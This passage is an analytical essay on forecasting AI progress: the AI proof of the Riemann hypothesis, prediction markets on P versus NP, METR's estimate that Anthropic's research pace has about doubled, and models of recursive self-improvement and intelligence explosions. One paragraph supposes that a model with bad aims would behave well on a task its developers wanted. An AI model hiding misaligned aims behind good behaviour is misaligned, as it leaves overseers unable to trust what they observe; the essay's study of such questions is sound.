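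Yudkowsky's position is closer to Marcus's than it first appears. He expects the methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test", which is roughly the limit Marcus would set. The proof is consistent with both views, but they differ on what falls within that limit. Yudkowsky includes the work of making AI better at making AI, whereas Marcus has medicine, business and robotics in mind and says little about AI research.

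### Shorter timelines without more doom

Snider (2026) argues in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that the proof is a fair reason to expect powerful AI soon but a bad reason to raise one's probability of catastrophe. He considers it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act with broad autonomy in the world. Claude also worked on a very hard problem for weeks with little supervision, and apparently neither gave up nor cheated. Researchers might therefore be able to hand much of the AI safety work to a similar system.

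His conclusion needs more than the claim that the proof is neutral about safety. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if powerful AI comes soon and 15% if it comes later. If the proof raises her probability that it comes soon from 40% to 70%, her overall risk goes from 21% to 25.5% without any bad news about alignment. To keep it at 21%, she must lower the 30% to about 24%. The proof therefore has to be evidence for safety with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, or half a bit.

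Claude's good behaviour may not provide even that much. A model with bad aims would also have had strong reason to work hard on a proof its developers wanted, so the behaviour was likely either way. The order in which abilities arrived is better evidence, if it is real, but one reader asked Snider how research like this differs from broad autonomy, other than in not needing a robot. Another reader pointed out that the update depends on how hard alignment is. The proof is excellent news if alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis. If alignment is far harder, or has no solution, the proof shows that AI is becoming powerful but doesn't help make it safe.

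### The market on P versus NP

P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Just before the week of the Riemann proof, the price on real-money markets implied a 5% chance that someone would settle it before 2028. By 25 November the price was above 50%. The odds had risen from 1/19 to above 1, a change of slightly more than four bits.

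The proof of the Riemann hypothesis alone would be a poor reason for such a large update, because number theorists already had a solved version of the problem to imitate. Stepanov's method had worked for curves. P versus NP had no such model until the night of 23 November, when Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP that computer scientists have treated as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof hours later (Herbst, 2026, *167 Years, Then a Week*). The next evening, OpenAI also settled how fast a computer can multiply two large grids of numbers.

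VP ≠ VNP is by far the most relevant of these results, because it is a solved analogue of P versus NP in the same field. A second proof of the same theorem is slight evidence of how widespread the ability is, but adds almost nothing about P versus NP. The result on multiplication is further evidence that AI can prove limits on computation, though VP ≠ VNP had already made that probable. If the Riemann proof doubled the odds and the complexity theory results together quadrupled them, the price should have risen from 5% to about 30%.

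Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, but he also thinks the market should already have been above 5%. The averaging rule for coherent forecasts supports him on the starting price. A market at 5% implies at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 50%. Traders who thought after October that a run of results like this had a 20% chance of coming should have been paying at least 10%. If the right price was 15%, the evidence needed to reach 50% falls from four bits to two and a half, and the rest of the jump corrected a starting price that was too low.

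His sharpest criticism is of how the market spread its probability over time. He thinks the 16% chance it gave to a verified solution in the remaining 37 days of 2026 was too high, and its prices for dates after 2028 were too low. Combined with the market's 50% chance of a solution before 2028, the 16% implies a 40% chance (34/84) of a solution during 2027 if none came earlier, or about 5% for every 37 days. Traders therefore considered a solution more than three times as likely in the last 37 days of 2026 as in an equal stretch of 2027, when AI will presumably be better. This makes sense only if they suspected that a company already had an unannounced proof. They had some reason to, since Alpöge's timeline ended four days before his announcement.

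## METR's finding that AI research at Anthropic has sped up

OpenAI's October theorem helped cause the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026 METR reported a broader effect of this kind. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mainly because AI was helping with the research. Forecasters had to correct for dependence between results in the earlier cases, but here that dependence is the claim in dispute, because if better AI speeds up research, each advance brings the next one forward.

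### What METR measured

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse requests for data, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

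The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Epoch AI's own index has the same weakness.

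The estimate also depends on which models are included. Adding recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). The unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and then continued at its old rate, an argument that the released models alone would allow. But when METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the gap: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

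Most of METR's team estimated that the rate had about doubled, but they would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. They had already taken the AECI result into account, so the 1.9 and the team's judgement are not two separate findings.

METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, which is close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecast. AI's part would be about 1.2 if the total speed-up is actually 1.3, and about 2.4 if it is 3.

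Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly doubled the pace of research. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two, and Brinsa reports that one indicator in it implied 1.97. A reader who took the public statement to mean about 1.3 would have greatly underestimated the speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

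### Conclusions without the evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Readers can partly check the estimate of the pace, because METR published the AECI scores. Cotra notes that the reasons for the estimate of AI's share are redacted, so readers can't check it in the same way.

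For the second estimate, a reader has to treat METR's conclusion as testimony. Suppose she thinks METR would conclude that AI is the main cause 80% of the time if it is, and 20% of the time if it isn't. The conclusion then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises her probability that AI is the main cause from 50% to 80%. However convincing METR found the hidden evidence, her ratio can't exceed 1/0.2, or 5, unless she lowers the 20% figure.

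METR's record gives some reason to lower it. In a review published in May, METR (2026) wrote that the evidence in an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion. METR also caught Anthropic counting a missing survey answer as a negative one. And METR was not confirming what it already believed, since Mowshowitz points out that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

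However, Anthropic controlled which data METR saw, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was about to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was urging the industry to slow down. Evidence of rapid progress could attract investors and support his warning, but it could also trigger the company's own safety threshold.

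Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but METR already took the hidden evidence into account in reaching its conclusion, so a reader who accepts the conclusion and then updates further because of that evidence counts it twice. Not all the redactions cover evidence for AI's role. dprkay points to one Anthropic researcher who favoured a non-AI explanation of the speed-up, and the company redacted what it was.

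### Feedback or outside inputs

Let C stand for the capability of a company's best model. If only outside inputs matter, compute and staff determine the rate of progress:

dC/dt = f(compute, staff)

With feedback, capability affects its own growth:

dC/dt = f(compute, staff, C)

An early success should raise a forecaster's probability of the next one under both theories. Under the first, it is evidence that the inputs are more productive than she thought, just as each theorem in OpenAI's release was evidence of the model's success rate. Under the second, it also makes the next success come sooner. Suppose improvements arrive once a month on average, and with feedback each one raises the pace by 10%. After ten improvements, the average wait is still a month under the first theory but about 12 days under the second.

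A run of early results therefore can't separate the theories without information about the inputs. Some other observations can:

| Observation | Outside inputs only | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs grow at their old rate | Progress keeps its old pace | Progress can speed up |
| A strong model exists, but staff can't use it yet | No effect on timing | Speed-up waits until they can |
| A rival has similar inputs but weaker AI tools | Similar pace | Slower pace |
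| The years after a speed-up | Pace follows the inputs | Pace tends to keep rising |

METR's finding on compute is the strongest evidence against the first theory. The evidence on staffing is less clear. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor.

METR dated each unreleased model by the day most employees could use it, which is the right date for testing for feedback, but we can hardly tell from the public data how long the feedback takes. In dprkay's fit with a jump at Mythos, starting the faster slope ten weeks later only changes it from 1.63 to 1.69 times the old slope.

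### Reinforcement learning as the cause

Research could also become easier while the inputs stay on trend. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's report came out, the pseudonymous writer argues that this happened at both leading companies, at different times. OpenAI's pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and the change shows up in released models. If coding agents had caused this second speed-up on top of the first, one might expect the frontier to be moving at four times its original pace, but each company sped up only once. On this account, the speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic a year after it reached OpenAI.

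METR had already allowed for part of this. It thought non-AI factors were important in late 2025, and warned that a slow stretch at Anthropic before then could exaggerate the later increase. METR would reply to an explanation like nostalgebraist's that the causes changed, and that by October 2026 AI was sustaining a pace that other factors had started. The public scores can't confirm that. OpenAI's faster pace continued in roughly a straight line after its 2024 break, when agents were too weak to explain it, so a speed-up from reinforcement learning can last for some time. The public evidence supports the two explanations about equally, and a reader who prefers METR's is mostly relying on its judgement of the redacted material.

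The two explanations predict different paces of research later on. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning's share of training compute is already too high to double again, so the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted for reinforcement learning may be close. If reinforcement learning is the main cause of the speedup, Anthropic's pace should then fall back. If feedback is strong enough to account for most of the doubling, the pace should hold or rise further.

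For comparison, *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) uses data that OpenAI published in November. Researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had risen about 900% since July, and each contributor was changing about eight times as much code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This is some evidence against a large effect of AI on research at OpenAI, and also at Anthropic if the two companies work in similar ways. However, researchers might be using the extra help to choose better experiments. The evidence also conflicts with the account of one Anthropic researcher, who told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas.

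### Davidson's three stages

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, separates two conclusions that people drew from METR's report. The first is that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and the second is that an *intelligence explosion* will follow, in which progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Davidson divides the feedback loop behind such an explosion into stages and considers what METR's report implies about each.

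| Stage | What it depends on | Davidson's revised view |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Better models add research labour | How much useful work a given gain in capability provides | Much stronger than he thought |
| 2. More labour adds research effort | Whether a shortage of compute for experiments wastes the extra labour | Somewhat stronger, but bottlenecks remain plausible |
| 3. More effort produces better models | How much progress a given amount of research yields | A little stronger |

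The stages multiply. Suppose AI has increased research labour by a factor L, a measures how well labour can substitute for compute, and m is the progress from each unit of effort compared with before. Leaving aside growth in the other inputs, the speed-up is

m × L^a

A forecaster who expected L = 2, a = ½ and m = 1 would have predicted a speed-up of 1.4. If she accepts that the true figure is 2, at least one of her numbers was too low. She can raise L to 4, a to 1, or m to 1.4, or raise each of them by less. If she doubts stage 1 and thinks AI has added only 20% to research labour (L = 1.2), raising a has little effect. Even with a = 1, she would need m = 1.67, so nearly all of her update would be to stage 3.

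Her probabilities shift in the same way. Suppose she gave stages 1 and 3 each an independent 20% chance of being much stronger than expected, and either would be enough to produce the speed-up.

| | Before | After the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| No special doubt about stage 1: | | |
| Stage 1 stronger | 20% | 56% |
| Stage 3 stronger | 20% | 56% |
| Doubtful about stage 1: | | |
| Stage 1 stronger | 5% | 21% |
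| Stage 3 stronger | 20% | 83% |

The method is the same as for the two explanations of the Riemann proof. The speed-up had a probability of 0.36 in the first case and 0.24 in the second, and dividing each starting probability by the figure for its case gives the last column. Someone who agrees with nostalgebraist about reinforcement learning therefore still has to conclude that research has recently been more productive than they thought, although that matters less for the future if those gains are about to run out.

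Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted material, estimates how strong stage 1 would have to be. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic improvements, so their growth rates add. If each supplied half the old growth and training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate. If algorithms supplied two thirds, the factor is 2.5. Because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, she uses a range of 2 to 3. She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so research output grows with the square root of labour, and AI must have multiplied labour by 4 to 9. Faster research also makes new ideas harder to find sooner, which raises her estimate of the labour multiplier to about 10.

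In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This agrees with Cotra's figure but only weakly supports it, because staff voted with emoji and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

### Short timelines without an explosion

The speed-up is evidence against one sceptical theory about stage 2. Some economists hold that compute strictly limits research, so extra labour alone achieves almost nothing. Davidson thinks a doubling of the pace rules this out. That is right if AI labour caused the doubling, but if reinforcement learning caused it, the theory could still be true.

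A bottleneck that takes effect later is much harder to rule out. The middle column below uses the formula (½L^(−½) + ½)^(−2), under which research effort never exceeds four times its old level, however much labour AI adds. The last column uses Cotra's square root, which has no ceiling.

| Labour multiplied by | Strict bottleneck | Ceiling of 4 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
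| 100 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.8 | 32 |

If algorithms supplied half the old growth, the last two columns imply overall speed-ups of about 1.7 and 2.1 at ten times the labour. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes both, so its finding barely helps to choose between them, although their consequences are very different once AI does nearly all the work. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Davidson also raises the possibility that many new algorithms only show their value in larger training runs. In that case, progress would slow if compute stopped growing, no matter how much labour AI supplied.

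Forecasts of full automation depend less on these questions. Suppose the pace had a 40% chance of doubling by late 2026 if AI will fully automate AI research by 2028, and a 5% chance if it won't, a likelihood ratio of 8. Among futures with automation by 2028, suppose the chance was 48% in those that lead to an explosion and 32% in those that don't, a ratio of only 1.5. The second ratio is small because progress should speed up for a while in both cases as AI takes over more of the work, even if ideas then get harder to find so quickly that the acceleration fades.

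A forecaster who started at 40% for automation and 50% for an explosion given automation should move to 84% and 60%. Her overall probability of an explosion from automation by 2028 rises from 20% to 51%, but it would have reached 42% even if her probability of an explosion given automation had stayed at 50%. Davidson similarly updated strongly towards short timelines and moderately towards an explosion, though he is still unsure whether an explosion will happen. He adds that full automation would make progress two or three times faster even without an explosion.

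### How soon acceleration can show

If the loop does accelerate, a careful observer might still take most of the available time to notice. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* works this out for a model in which ideas arrive at random and each multiplies capability by the same amount. With steady exponential growth, ideas keep arriving at a constant average rate. With an explosion, each idea raises the arrival rate by a constant percentage. If ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the rate, the number of ideas an observer needs to tell the two apart is approximately

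n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

where z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of error in each direction. The cube root comes from the way the evidence accumulates. After k ideas the logarithm of the rate is higher by kℓ, and the evidence from each wait grows with the square of that difference. The first n waits therefore provide about ℓ²n³/3 in total, which has to reach (2z)². The early waits say almost nothing, and most of the evidence comes from the last few.

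The paper's illustrative values have capability doubling every 4.5 months at first. With those values, the formula gives:

| Gain from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time needed | Average time to the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129 | 7 months | 17 months |
| 10% | 29 | 11 months | 17 months |
| 100% | 8 | 17 months | 19 months |

The formula is accurate only for small ideas, so the last row is approximate. The observer has her answer well before halfway if progress comes in many small steps, but only just before the end if it comes in a few large ones. Someone outside a company is closer to the bottom of the table, because she sees only new models, each of which combines many ideas.

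These figures also assume an ideal observer who sees every useful idea, knows the original rate and knows exactly how much acceleration to look for. METR's baseline is uncertain because Anthropic had a slow stretch before late 2025. An observer who has to estimate the original rate from the same waits needs about 59% more ideas, which raises the number from 29 to 46 and the time from 11 months to 14. Outsiders also have to rely on indirect measures. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday, but according to the paper, this doesn't measure effective research labour.

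The timing stays uncertain even after the observer has detected the acceleration. If each idea is worth 10% and the observer knows every parameter, the standard deviation of the time remaining is about 14% of its average, however close the explosion is.

Acceleration also needn't end in the explosion the paper describes. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of accelerating population growth and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can stay faster than any exponential forever without reaching infinity at a finite date. One of his examples is dA/dt = A log A, where each tenfold gain in capability A adds a fixed amount to the relative growth rate, whereas in the paper's model it multiplies the rate. The two theories look much the same at first. If both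 start with the same growth rate and the same initial acceleration, and each new idea is worth 10%, an observer needs to see about 54 ideas to tell the theories apart, and those take nearly 15 of the 17 months to arrive.

Ord suggests watching the *generation time*, the time from one model to the better model it helps to build. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero, and training and testing a new model limit how far it can shrink. METR's chart shows when most of Anthropic's staff could first use each model, including unreleased ones, so later versions of the chart could show whether generation times are getting shorter.
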